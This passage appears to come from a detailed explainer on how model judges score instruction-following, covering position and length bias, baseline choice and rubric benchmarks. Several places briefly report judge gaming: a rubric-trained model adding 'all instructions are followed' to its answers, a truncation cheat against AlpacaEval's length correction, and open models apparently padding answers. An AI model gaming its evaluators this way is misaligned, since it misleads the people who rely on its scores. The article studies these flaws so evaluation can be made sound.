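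A judge, usually GPT-4 Turbo, compares each answer with one from an older GPT-4. It first writes its own answer to the prompt, then rates its preference on a five-point scale from strongly favouring one answer to strongly favouring the other. It judges each pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped, so each model gets 1,000 verdicts at a cost of about $20. The team turns these verdicts into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, as Chatbot Arena does with votes. To estimate the margin of error, they resample the verdicts at random 100 times and measure how much the scores change.

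GPT-4 Turbo both chose the prompts and judged the answers. The team checked the model's choice of prompts against the majority judgment of three other models and found 85.6% agreement, but did not check it against human judgments. As a judge, GPT-4 Turbo ranked OpenAI's models slightly higher than human voters did and Anthropic's lower. Combining its judgments with those of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro reduced this bias.

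### One verdict for the whole answer

In MT-Bench's pairwise prompt, Zheng and colleagues tell the judge to choose the assistant that "follows the user's instructions and answers the user's question better". They list six things to consider: helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. Their prompt for grading a single answer lists the same six but doesn't mention following instructions. AlpacaEval's judge only has to rank the two outputs by preference.

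None of the three benchmarks scores individual instructions. A few lines of code could verify "Start every sentence with the letter A", but MT-Bench has no verifiers. A rewritten blog post that gets 7 out of 10 may have followed that instruction but been dull, or it may have been lively but started two sentences with "The". A developer would have to read the answer or the judge's explanation to find out which.

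Supporters of model judges can reply that a reader of the blog post doesn't score each instruction separately either. Zheng and colleagues still list the single number as a limitation, because it combines qualities such as accuracy and creativity that a more complete evaluation would separate.

### Which answer the judge reads first

The order in which a judge reads two answers can decide which one it prefers. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each first-turn MT-Bench question twice, which produced 80 pairs of very similar answers. They gave each pair to three judges in both orders.

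| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Favoured the first answer | Favoured the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |

The remaining verdicts were in a format that the team's program couldn't read. Claude-v1 also favoured whichever assistant was called "Assistant A", so its consistency rose to 56.2% when the team renamed the assistants.

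The judges' prompt already included a warning against position bias. Leaving out both the warning and the request for an explanation lowered GPT-4's consistency only from 65.0% to 62.5%, so the warning evidently did little. Adding three sample verdicts to the prompt raised consistency to 77.5%, but it made each call four times as expensive, and GPT-4's verdicts matched people's about as often as before.

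These were deliberately hard cases, since people might not have been able to separate the answers either. When GPT-4 compared GPT-3.5 with the much weaker LLaMA-13B, it gave the same verdict in both orders 98.8% of the time. Consistency also varied by subject, from 86% on mathematics and coding questions to 42% on writing and 36% on the humanities. This is a problem for the case for model judges, because position bias was worst on the open-ended questions that programs can't score.

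One simple remedy is to judge every pair in both orders and count a win only if the verdicts match, as in the agreement study. Another is to randomise the order, as AlpacaEval does. Suppose a judge picks the first answer regardless of quality in 30% of comparisons, and model A wins 60% of the rest. If A's answer always came first, A would win $0.7 \times 60\% + 30\% = 72\%$ of the time. With a random order, A would win half of the comparisons decided by position, bringing its total to $42\% + 15\% = 57\%$. Judging both orders also gives 57% if a tie counts as half a win, with less random variation but twice as many calls to the judge.

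Either remedy stops position from giving one model an advantage, but it doesn't show which answer the judge would otherwise have preferred in the pairs that position decided. A's real lead of 60 to 40 therefore shrinks to 57 to 43.

### Which baseline to compare with

Comparing 22 models with each other takes 231 comparisons per prompt. Using one of them as a baseline for the rest takes 21, which is why AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard use a baseline. The method assumes that if model A beats the baseline and the baseline beats model B, then A would beat B. Judges sometimes break this rule on individual prompts, but the hope is that the exceptions average out.

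Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tested how much the choice of baseline (which they call the "anchor") matters. They had five judges compare every pair of 22 models on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard's second version, which produced about 866,000 verdicts. They then calculated the ranking that each model would have produced as the only baseline, and compared it with the ranking from all the pairs.

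They compared rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs of models that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best baseline was Gemma 3 27B, a mid-ranking model, at 0.957, which means that 5 of the 231 pairs were in the wrong order. The worst was OpenAI's o3, the strongest of the 22 models, at 0.818, with 21 pairs in the wrong order. (A summary table in the same paper has both correlations slightly higher, with the same gap.) Weak models also made poor baselines.

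A very strong baseline makes most prompts uninformative. On about 500 of the 750, o3 beat every other model. If models A and B both lose to o3 on a prompt, the result doesn't show which of them is better. The same is true when both beat a very weak baseline. The team therefore measured how often two models got different results against the same baseline. This happened 45% of the time with o3 and 61% with o3 Mini, the most informative baseline.

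Even with a good baseline, Arena-Hard's second version (750 prompts) and AlpacaEval (805) are too small to separate similar models. Suppose model A does better than model B on 55% of the prompts where their results differ. A developer needs 617 such prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting this lead, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. That takes a benchmark of about 1,012 prompts with o3 Mini as the baseline, or 1,372 with o3. Both benchmarks are large enough to detect moderate leads. If A does better on 60% of the prompts where results differ, a benchmark of 251 to 341 prompts is enough, depending on the baseline.

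The choice of baseline affected the correlation with Chatbot Arena's human ranking at least as much as the choice of judge. The correlation varied by 0.18 across the five judges when they compared every pair. For any one judge, changing the baseline moved it by 0.18 to 0.31. All five judges were open models, so commercial ones might be less sensitive to the baseline.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend comparing every pair when there are only three models, since this takes no more judgments than comparing each model with an outside baseline. For a full leaderboard, they suggest using a mid-ranking baseline and running a small trial first. Ten prompts were enough to identify the least informative baselines. The baseline won't stay mid-ranking as models improve, and replacing it means judging all the older models again.

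### Which of these benchmarks are still in use

Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval are both still in use in 2026. Arena-Hard's second version has 500 new difficult prompts and 250 for creative writing. Its judges are GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5, according to SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto*, a summary of the project's code. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used the same prompts with DeepSeek-V3 and with two sizes each of OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Alibaba's Qwen3. The original version is still available as a dataset on Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* page, which has GPT-4's verdicts on 72 models, with o1-mini, from September 2024, at the top.

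EvalScope, a toolkit for running benchmarks, still uses AlpacaEval's old judge and baseline. According to its *alpaca_eval* page, the default judge is a November 2023 preview of GPT-4 Turbo, and the baseline answers also come from GPT-4 Turbo. EvalScope reports only the ordinary win rate, so its results aren't comparable with the length-controlled ones on AlpacaEval's leaderboard. The anchor study suggests that this baseline is now poor for comparing the leading models, which should beat it on most prompts.

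It is less clear whether developers still rely on MT-Bench. GPT-4 scored 8.99 out of 10 on it in 2023, which left little room for stronger models to score higher.

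## The case for judging each requirement separately

The third approach keeps the model judge but replaces its overall verdict with a rubric of yes-or-no questions. For the rewritten Hawaii post, these might include "Does every sentence start with A?" and "Is the text still a travel blog post?" A rubric can cover tone as well as countable requirements, and the separate verdicts show which requirements a response missed.

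### From a prompt to a rubric

*InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024) splits 500 instructions into 2,250 yes-or-no questions. An expert wrote the questions for each instruction, and a second expert checked them. One instruction asks for ten one-sentence hotel reviews from different customers, five positive and five negative, followed by a two-sentence summary. Each review has to begin with "CUSTOMER" and a number. This becomes eight questions, including whether the text contains hotel reviews, whether each review is one sentence long, and whether the summary captures the overall sentiment. If even one review has two sentences, the answer to the length question is "no."

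Some questions remain vague. Another instruction asks for a questionnaire to help hotel guests write reviews, and one of the questions for judging the response is whether the questionnaire is helpful. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that people disagree about what "helpful" means. Splitting the prompt confines that disagreement to one question but doesn't settle it.

*FollowBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) builds prompts up instead of splitting them, starting with a simple request and adding up to five constraints, one at a time. "Recommend 5 films to me" becomes a request for five Chinese films, then for five Chinese films released before 1990. Programs check the answers to closed questions, and GPT-4 judges the rest. GPT-4 is given every earlier version of the prompt and has to identify the added constraints before marking each one, so it partly writes the rubric it applies.

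### A word limit and a tone

Suppose three models reply to the prompt "Write a notice telling residents that the lift will be out of service on Tuesday from 9 to 12. Use at most 30 words and sound apologetic."

The first is blunt:

> The lift will be out of service on Tuesday from 9 to 12. Residents must use the stairs. Do not call the office about this.

The second is polite but long:

> The lift will be out of service on Tuesday from 9 to 12 while engineers replace a worn cable. We know this is inconvenient, and we are very sorry to everyone who relies on the lift.

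The third leaves out the news:

> Sorry! We are so sorry. We truly apologise.

| Question | Who checks | Blunt notice (25 words) | Long notice (39 words) | Bare apology (8 words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it tell residents that the lift will be out of service? | judge | yes | yes | no |
| Does it give the day and the hours? | judge | yes | yes | no |
| Does it have at most 30 words? | program | yes | no | yes |
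| Does it sound apologetic? | judge | no | yes | yes |

The first two notices each meet three of the four requirements, but they miss different ones. A building manager with a small display screen would reject the long one, and a manager who expects angry residents would reject the blunt one. Picking a single winner would mean guessing which manager wrote the prompt.

### Adding up the answers

Rubric benchmarks use the same two counts as IFEval: the share of requirements met, and the share of prompts with every requirement met. Let $r_{ij}$ be 1 if the answer to prompt $i$ meets requirement $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let prompt $i$ have $m_i$ requirements. Over $N$ prompts,

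$$\text{share met} = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j r_{ij}}{\sum_i m_i} \qquad\qquad \text{all met} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \prod_j r_{ij}$$

InFoBench measures the share of requirements a response meets. FollowBench reports that share and also whether the response meets every requirement. The blunt notice and the long one each score 75% on the first measure and zero on the second.

The first count gives every requirement equal weight, although residents need to know the hours more than they need an apology. *TOWER* (2024) proposes weighting InFoBench's questions according to a model-generated tree of the instruction's parts.

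Equal weights also give the bare apology half marks for a useless notice. Wen, Ke and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition*, address a related problem with their benchmark ComplexBench, which has 1,150 instructions and 5,306 questions. Some questions have prerequisites, and if an answer fails a prerequisite, it also fails every question that depends on it. If $\text{Dep}(q)$ is the set of prerequisites for question $q$, the adjusted verdict is

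$$r'_q = r_q \times \prod_{p \in \text{Dep}(q)} r_p$$

Wen and colleagues use this rule for prompts that set several tasks in sequence and for prompts with conditions. In one of their examples, the model has to describe a painting in English if it contains an animal and in Chinese if it doesn't. The painting is the Mona Lisa, so the description should be in Chinese. Suppose the Chinese description also had to give the year the Mona Lisa was painted. A model that wrote in English and gave the year would get no credit for the year, because it had followed the wrong branch.

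The first of two branches was the correct one in about 70% of these prompts, so a model that always followed the first branch would have looked competent. The test set therefore includes extra versions of the prompts with different conditions, such as a painting of a galloping horse. On prompts with nested conditions, GPT-4 got every version of a prompt fully right only 14.9% of the time.

If the same rule applied to the notice, with every question depending on the first, the bare apology's score would fall to zero. So would the score for "Scattering." as an explanation of why the sky is blue. This works only if the rubric includes the request itself. ComplexBench often includes it, as a question about whether the answer completes the basic task.

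### Whether people agree more with a rubric

Qin and colleagues had three experts grade five models' answers to 50 instructions on a scale of 1 to 5, then judge the same answers with the rubrics. For each pair of answers, they checked whether the experts agreed on which was better or that the two were equal. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.284 with grades and 0.532 with rubrics. The experts always used the rubrics second, when they had already read the answers, which may explain some of the gain.

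GPT-4 matched the experts' majority verdict on 89% of the questions, compared with 84% for a majority of three crowd workers. GPT-4 cost $19.40, the crowd workers cost $187.50, and the experts cost about $1,416.

Wen and colleagues tested whether rubrics also predict overall preferences. People compared 500 pairs of answers, choosing one or calling a tie. GPT-4's grades from 1 to 10 matched their choices 51.2% of the time. Rubrics raised this to 57.4%, and rubrics with prerequisites to 61.4%. The gain from adding prerequisites is small for a sample of 500, but the total gain of ten points is fairly convincing. But even the best method failed to match people's choices on nearly four pairs in ten. Either the verdicts were often wrong or people cared about things that the rubrics didn't cover.

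### AdvancedIF

*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), a more recent example from Meta, uses 1,645 conversations collected through Surge, a company that supplies expert annotators. Whoever wrote a prompt also wrote its rubric of up to 20 questions, which reduces the risk of a rubric based on a misreading of the prompt. Other people then reviewed the rubrics several times.

One rubric is for a list of hikes in the Ozarks. Its seven questions include whether the answer recommends five to eight hikes, whether each trail's name is in a bold, italic and underlined header, and whether the hikes run from shortest to longest by time. The example answer meets six requirements and fails one because its headers are only bold. OpenAI's o3-mini judges answers to the benchmark, and an answer gets credit only if it meets every requirement, so this one would get none.

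| Model | Complex single prompts | Instructions from earlier in the conversation | System prompts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.9% | 73.9% | 72.8% | 77.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.4% | 73.3% | 67.3% | 74.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.5% | 67.1% | 59.5% | 68.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 75.9% | 61.8% | 53.8% | 63.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.1% | 57.1% | 59.4% | 62.9% |

(A system prompt contains the standing instructions a company gives its chatbot before a conversation starts.) These 2025 models had more room to improve here than on IFEval. But the annotators kept only prompts that a model had already failed, so the scores probably understate how often these models follow ordinary instructions.

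The scores also depend on o3-mini as the judge. He et al. compared its verdicts with human ones using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a judge gives wrong positive verdicts or misses cases that deserve them. o3-mini scored 0.723. Llama 4 Maverick, one of Meta's own models, scored 0.515 before training on human verdicts and 0.728 after.

Requiring a "yes" on every requirement magnifies some of these mistakes, because one wrong "no" fails the whole answer. If an answer meets all seven of its requirements and the judge is independently right about each one 95% of the time, the judge will pass that answer only about 70% of the time ($0.95^7$). o3-mini probably makes few such mistakes, since GPT-5 scored 86.9% on complex single prompts, which average 7.4 requirements. If o3-mini wrongly failed even 2% of the requirements that answers had met, a perfect model would score only about 86%.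 Its errors are therefore probably more often undeserved passes, which would make the scores too high.

### How often judges get a requirement wrong

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, June 2026) introduces RuVerBench, which tests the judges directly. It contains 2,458 pairs, each with one model output and one requirement. The outputs are research reports averaging about 7,100 tokens (words or parts of words) and records of programming sessions averaging 49,400. Two groups of people independently labelled every pair and agreed on 90.4% of them. The researchers rechecked the rest.

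Eighteen models then judged the pairs. The main measure was balanced accuracy, which averages a judge's accuracy on requirements that the output met and its accuracy on those it didn't. A judge that always answered "yes" would score 50%, no matter how many requirements the outputs met.

| Judge | Research reports | Programming sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2% | 84.3% |
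| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6% | 61.7% |
| Human reference | 94.5% | 90.5% |

The best judge on each kind of output was about as accurate as people, while a small older model did little better than guessing on the reports. In one example, a hidden instruction tells an assistant never to reveal passwords or keys and never to mention this rule. A user asks for a key, and the assistant refuses but explains that a rule forbids sharing it. The judge had to check whether the answer avoided quoting or paraphrasing the hidden instructions, but it passed the answer because the assistant had refused.

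Peng and colleagues found two common types of error. Judges accepted partial evidence as if it met the whole requirement, or added conditions the requirement didn't contain. Gemini, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus mostly made different mistakes, with an average overlap of 16% on reports and 21% on programming sessions. Asking several models might therefore catch more errors than asking one model repeatedly. Repeated votes from the same judge helped, but the gains mostly stopped after three to five votes.

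The study also tested whether judges are more accurate when they check requirements one at a time. On programming sessions, every judge tested was less accurate when it checked four or five requirements in one call, often by ten points or more. On research reports, the differences were small and mixed. Judging requirements separately therefore seems most useful when the evidence is long and scattered, although it requires more calls to the judge.

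These figures apply to the fairly clear requirements left after the team removed about 6% of the original set, including those that depended on personal taste or missing information. "Sound apologetic" might be harder to judge than most of what remained. Chat answers are also much shorter than these outputs. Another benchmark, RubricEval, covers short chats, but Peng and colleagues note that it has few human labels.

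### Dividing the work between programs and judges

A rubric can use programs as well as a model to judge answers. In Wen and colleagues' comparison with human verdicts, programs could check 17% of the questions. On those questions, GPT-4 alone agreed with people 82.0% of the time. Agreement rose to 95.4% when GPT-4 only extracted the relevant part of the answer and a program checked it. This extraction matters when, for example, a word limit applies only to a summary that follows hotel reviews.

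Training experiments also provide evidence. In *VERIF*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) trained an open model, Tulu 3 SFT, by reinforcement learning on about 22,000 instructions. Programs checked constraints on length, format and keywords, and a model judge checked the others. The reward was the average of the two verdicts. The team then repeated the training with parts of the reward removed and tested the resulting models on IFEval and on CFBench, which covers a wider range of constraints.

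| Reward used in training | IFEval | CFBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 68.4% | 63.0% |
| Programs and judge together | 84.5% | 72.0% |
| Judge checks everything | 81.7% | 70.0% |
| Judge only, ignoring constraints that programs can check | 76.2% | 73.0% |
| Programs only, ignoring the other constraints | 74.7% | 59.0% |

Removing the reward for constraints that programs can check lowered the IFEval score by about eight points but did not lower the CFBench score. Removing the judge lowered the CFBench score by 13 points, to below the model's starting score, and the IFEval score by almost ten, even though IFEval uses only programs to check responses.

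Only the judge checked about 78% of the constraints in the training data, so removing the judge also removed most of what the model could learn from. The result therefore doesn't show that judges are more accurate than programs. The judge also gave one verdict on all of its constraints together, so the experiment supports dividing the work between programs and a judge but doesn't test asking the judge about each constraint separately.

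A smaller experiment in the same paper measured how often each method picked the better of two answers when one of them broke a constraint. When the broken constraint concerned length, format or keywords, programs picked correctly 60.6% of the time and the judge 31.5%. When it concerned style or content, programs were correct 13.2% of the time and the judge 48.1%. The low figures presumably include cases in which a method gave both answers the same verdict. Using programs for the first kind of constraint and the judge for the second gave 58.1% overall, better than either alone.

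Su, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*, go further and have a model decide how to divide the work. "Neuro-symbolic" means combining a neural network, here a language model, with formal logic. The model first lists the constraints in a prompt and writes a logical formula that connects them. If $A$ means that the painting contains an animal, $E$ that the description is in English and $C$ that it is in Chinese, the Mona Lisa prompt becomes

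$$(A \rightarrow E) \land (\lnot A \rightarrow C)$$

The model then writes a short program for each constraint that code can check. If a constraint depends on meaning, the model writes a question for a model judge instead. A logic solver, a program that works out whether a formula holds, combines the results.

Su and colleagues tested this on 820 answers to writing prompts, 429 of which broke the instructions. GPT-4.1, working as an ordinary judge, wrongly passed 347 of those 429, often because it estimated word counts instead of counting. With the new system, it wrongly passed 23. F1 rose from 69.1% to 94.8%. When the system used the logical formula but no programs to check the constraints, F1 was 84.0%.

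The system needs a capable model. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini, F1 was 37.3%, compared with 66.6% when the same model acted as an ordinary judge. GPT-4o-mini misclassified constraints in 508 of the 820 prompts. For instance, it sometimes tested whether a text was about education by searching for the word "education". Even GPT-4.1 produced 23 wrong passes, because it altered the answers while copying them into the checking programs, which then correctly passed the altered text.

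The test also favoured the method. The team built the test themselves, and tone and topic were the only constraints that depended on meaning. They chose these two because people disagree about them less than about qualities such as clarity.

Separate verdicts can also help a model correct its answer. Su and colleagues took nine prompts that GPT-4.1 had failed and asked it to try again. When they told it which constraint it had broken and how, it fixed all nine answers in fewer than five attempts. When they told it only that it had failed, three answers were still wrong after 15 attempts.

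### Who chooses the requirements

Experts wrote the rubrics for InFoBench and AdvancedIF, but this is slow. In *XIFBench* (2025), GPT-4o extracts the questions from each prompt, and two people check a 10% sample. He et al. trained Llama 4 Maverick to write rubrics, which raised the F1 score for matching experts' requirements from 0.639 to 0.790. If the trained model missed requirements about as often as it added them, roughly one in five of its requirements had no match in the experts' rubric. Even a perfect judge would not correct these differences, because it can answer only the questions in the rubric.

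*XIFBench* checks that the prompt states each requirement explicitly. This stops GPT-4o from inventing requirements, but it also excludes those that users leave unsaid, such as that a soup should be edible. Qin and colleagues likewise limit InFoBench mainly to explicit intentions. Rubric writers who add unstated requirements have to guess what the user wanted, and their guesses will differ.

Gaps in a rubric can become more serious when developers train a model on it, because the model can learn to exploit them. He and colleagues found that their model learned to add remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers, which misled the judge into passing them. They then added two questions to every rubric, one about such remarks and one about whether the answer was complete.

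An answer can also meet every requirement and still be false. Qin and colleagues left truthfulness out of InFoBench, and He and colleagues avoided prompts that overlapped with factual accuracy. ComplexBench does include questions about accuracy, but the judge then has to know the facts. The rubric for the Ozarks hikes has questions about whether each hike has a time, whether the time is in the right format, and whether the hikes are in order of length, but none about whether the times are right. An answer could list a six-hour trail as taking two hours, put it in the matching place in the list, and pass.

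## Whether model judges reward length

In 2024, Dubois and colleagues showed that a model could raise its AlpacaEval score by writing more. They had the same model, GPT-4 Turbo, answer the 805 instructions in three ways. With no extra prompt it scored 50.0%, because it was also the benchmark's baseline and was being compared with itself. Its win rate rose to 64.3% when they added "Answer with as much detail as possible", and fell to 22.9% when they asked it to be as concise as possible while still giving all the necessary information.

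Weaker models also scored higher when the prompt asked for detail. Claude 2.1 rose from 15.7% to 24.4%, well above the normal scores of Mixtral 8x7B (18.3%) and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 (15.8%), so one extra line in the prompt changed the ranking.

These swings don't prove the judge was wrong, because an answer with as much detail as possible may contain more useful facts, and many readers would prefer it. AlpacaEval's developers originally chose not to adjust scores for length because the people whose votes they studied also favoured longer answers.

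That reasoning became weaker once AlpacaEval had a public leaderboard. Length can be a fair clue to quality when nobody is exploiting it, since a model that knows more will often have more to write. Once developers train or prompt models to write at length for its own sake, length stops indicating quality, but the judge still rewards it.

### The length-controlled win rate

To correct for this, Dubois and colleagues estimate what a model's win rate would be if its answers were the same length as the baseline's. They use logistic regression, a standard way to predict a probability from several inputs.

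Logistic regression works with log-odds. A probability $p$ has log-odds of $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below. Log-odds are useful because separate influences can be added together. The logistic function, $\text{logistic}(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$, which the Bradley-Terry model also uses, then converts the total back into a probability.

Suppose model $m$ and baseline $b$ both answer instruction $x$. Let $\Delta$ be the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and let $s$ be the standard deviation of $\Delta$ over all the instructions. The regression predicts that the judge prefers the model's answer with probability

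$$q = \text{logistic}\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\tanh\!\big(\tfrac{\Delta}{s}\big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

The model term is the general advantage of one model over the other. In the length term, $\phi_{m,b}$ measures how strongly a difference in length affects the judge's verdict on these two models.

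The instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others. If the baseline is bad at programming, for example, many models will beat it on programming questions, whatever the length of their answers. $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the instruction, and the $\psi$ values set how much a model's results depend on it. Accounting for this variation makes the effect of length easier to estimate, but the term doesn't itself correct a bias.

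The function tanh is an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1 that is nearly straight around zero and flattens out on both sides. Dubois and colleagues chose it because they expected extra length to have strongly diminishing returns. One extra paragraph may make the judge favor a response, but ten won't have ten times the effect. The following table shows the difference for two equally good models, with an invented value of 0.6 for $\phi$.

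| Extra length, in standard deviations | Predicted preference with tanh | Without tanh |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 61% | 65% |
| 2 | 64% | 77% |
| 4 | 65% | 92% |

Without tanh, a few enormous answers could have a large influence on the estimate of $\phi$.

To get the length-controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues fit the regression to the judge's actual preferences and then set $\Delta$ to zero. Since $\tanh(0) = 0$, the length term disappears, and averaging over the $N$ instructions gives

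$$\text{length-controlled win rate} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_x \text{logistic}\big(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\big)$$

In the second row of the table, the length term is $0.6 \times \tanh(1) \approx 0.46$ and the other terms are zero. The raw prediction is therefore $\text{logistic}(0.46)$, or 61%, and the adjusted one is $\text{logistic}(0)$, or 50%. An equally good model whose answers were shorter by the same amount would go from 39% to 50%.

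The adjusted figure keeps the symmetry of an ordinary win rate, because swapping the two models changes the sign of every term in the formula. Dividing the win rate by answer length, a more obvious correction, generally loses this symmetry.

A joint regression on all the models first estimates how difficult each instruction is. A separate regression for each model then uses those difficulties to estimate the model's own $\theta$, $\phi$ and $\psi$ from its 805 comparisons. Because these parameters are fitted separately for each model, adding a new model to the leaderboard doesn't change the other models' scores.

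### What the adjustment changed

The table below gives the win rates from the prompting experiment before and after the adjustment.

| Model | Concise (raw → adjusted) | Normal (raw → adjusted) | Detailed (raw → adjusted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% → 41.9% | 50.0% → 50.0% | 64.3% → 51.6% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% → 21.6% | 15.8% → 30.2% | 23.2% → 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% → 18.2% | 15.7% → 25.3% | 24.4% → 30.3% |
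| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% → 23.0% | 18.3% → 23.7% | 24.6% → 23.2% |

GPT-4 Turbo's scores ranged over 41 points before the adjustment and about 10 afterwards. Dubois and colleagues also measured the spread of each model's three scores relative to their size. Across all the models they tested, this normalised standard deviation fell from 25% to 10%. The adjustment worked almost perfectly for Mixtral and much less well for Claude 2.1, which still gained five points by adding detail.

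The adjustment also changed the leaderboard rankings. The June 2023 GPT-4, whose answers were a little over half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places. An open model from Snorkel, whose answers were more than a quarter longer than the baseline's, fell eight. Proprietary models generally rose, and the models that fell most were open ones that had gone through RLHF. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with the idea that some open models had been exploiting the judge's bias toward longer answers. The new ranking also agreed better with Chatbot Arena's.

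A correction for length gives developers a new way to cheat. They could cut every answer to a few characters, except the very good ones that are about as long as the baseline's. The model would then lose nearly every comparison where its answer is short and win many where the lengths match. A naive regression would attribute the losses entirely to short answers and predict a high win rate at equal length.

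Dubois and colleagues tried this on GPT-4's answers. The mutilated answers had an ordinary win rate of 3.7% but a length-controlled win rate of 25.9%. They therefore added regularisation, a small penalty on large values of $\phi$, so that the regression explains bad results by the model term first and uses length only for what remains. This reduced the mutilated answers' length-controlled win rate to 12.2% and had almost no effect on models whose answers had not been manipulated.

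They also compared their method with two simpler ones. The length-balanced win rate is the average of two win rates, one on prompts where the model's answer was longer than the baseline's and one on prompts where it was shorter. The length-normalised win rate divides the score by a function of the average difference in length.

| Method | Spread across the three prompts | Points gained by the truncation cheat |
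|---|---|---|
| Ordinary win rate | 26% | 0.0 |
| Length-controlled | 10% | 8.5 |
| Length-normalised | 15% | 3.6 |
| Length-balanced | 15% | 40.8 |

The paper gives the first spread as 25% in its text and 26% in its table. The length-balanced rate is easy to cheat because half of the score can depend on a few prompts. If a model has only five answers longer than the baseline's and wins on all five, that half of its score is perfect.

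### What the regression cannot separate

The length-controlled win rate assumes that answers should be compared at equal length, which Dubois and colleagues list among its limitations. This is reasonable if the extra words are padding, but longer answers often contain more information. One answer to the question about the blue sky might explain only scattering, while a longer one also explains why the sky isn't violet and why sunsets are red. A judge that prefers the longer answer because of those explanations isn't biased.

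The regression can't distinguish a judge that rewards useful explanation from one that rewards padding, because length is the only property of the answers it uses. If a model wins mainly on the prompts where it wrote more than usual, the regression attributes those wins to length. Given the same verdicts, it would do so whether the extra sentences explained something or repeated the previous paragraph.

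Some evidence suggests that content explains much of model judges' preference for longer answers. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for wordiness, describes a 2024 analysis that split the win rate into how desirable an answer is regardless of its length and how much information it carries. The analysis concluded that longer answers win mainly because they carry more information. The paper also cites a finding that GPT-4 systematically preferred long answers even when they were wrong, a preference that extra information can't justify. Both effects were probably present in AlpacaEval's scores.

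GPT-4 Turbo's adjusted score for concise answers, 41.9%, is about eight points below the 50% baseline. The regression may have failed to remove some length bias, or the concise answers may have left out things that readers wanted, in which case the lower score is fair.

The method has a different problem when the user has asked for brevity. If a prompt allows 50 words and the baseline writes 120, an answer of equal length would break the limit, so it makes little sense to compare the two at equal length. A sensible judge would reward length on some prompts and penalize it on prompts with a limit, but the regression can't represent this because it has only one $\phi$ for each model, covering all 805 instructions.

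The regression also works best when a model writes more than the baseline on some prompts and less on others, because the regression can then compare the judge's verdicts in the two situations. If a model's answers are always about 1,000 words longer, the length term is nearly the same on every prompt, and the data can't show whether the model wins through quality or length. The penalty on $\phi$ makes the regression attribute more of the wins to quality, so a consistently long-winded model might keep much of its unfair advantage.

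An experiment can avoid most of these problems by changing the length of an answer while keeping its content the same. Several 2026 studies do this with newer judges.

### Two measures of the same judges

The largest recent audit, *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), tested 21 judges released between April 2024 and March 2026 on 2,391 pairs of MT-Bench answers, without editing them. For each judge, it computed the Pearson correlation between the verdict and the difference in length between the two answers. This correlation ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship. The highest value was 0.0103, for GPT-4o-mini. Norman and colleagues conclude that people who check judges no longer need to give length bias much prominence, at least with standard prompts for comparing two answers. However, they used only one such prompt and suppressed the models' built-in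 reasoning as far as they could.

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, ran an experiment on five of the judges in the larger audit. The main test used 50 pairs, each made up of an answer and an expanded version about 2.8 times as long. A judge could choose either answer or declare a tie, and Soumik counts a tie as correct. The bias score is the share of pairs where the judge chose the longer answer minus the share where it chose the shorter one.

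| Judge | Correlation with length, ordinary answers (Norman and colleagues) | Preference for the longer answer, expanded answers (Soumik) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0011 | +0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0025 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0009 | +0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0031 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0035 | −0.12 |

By one measure, the five judges are indistinguishable and free of bias. By the other, three of them clearly favour longer answers. (Claude's preference for shorter answers amounts to a difference of six pairs, so it could be chance.)

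One possible reason is that a correlation on ordinary answers mixes a judge's bias with real differences in quality. Suppose the longer answer is better in 60 of 100 pairs. A perfect judge would pick the longer answer 60 times, so its verdicts would correlate with length. Another judge is biased against long answers and wrongly rejects 10 of those 60. It picks the longer answer 50 times, so its correlation is about zero and it appears less biased than the perfect judge.

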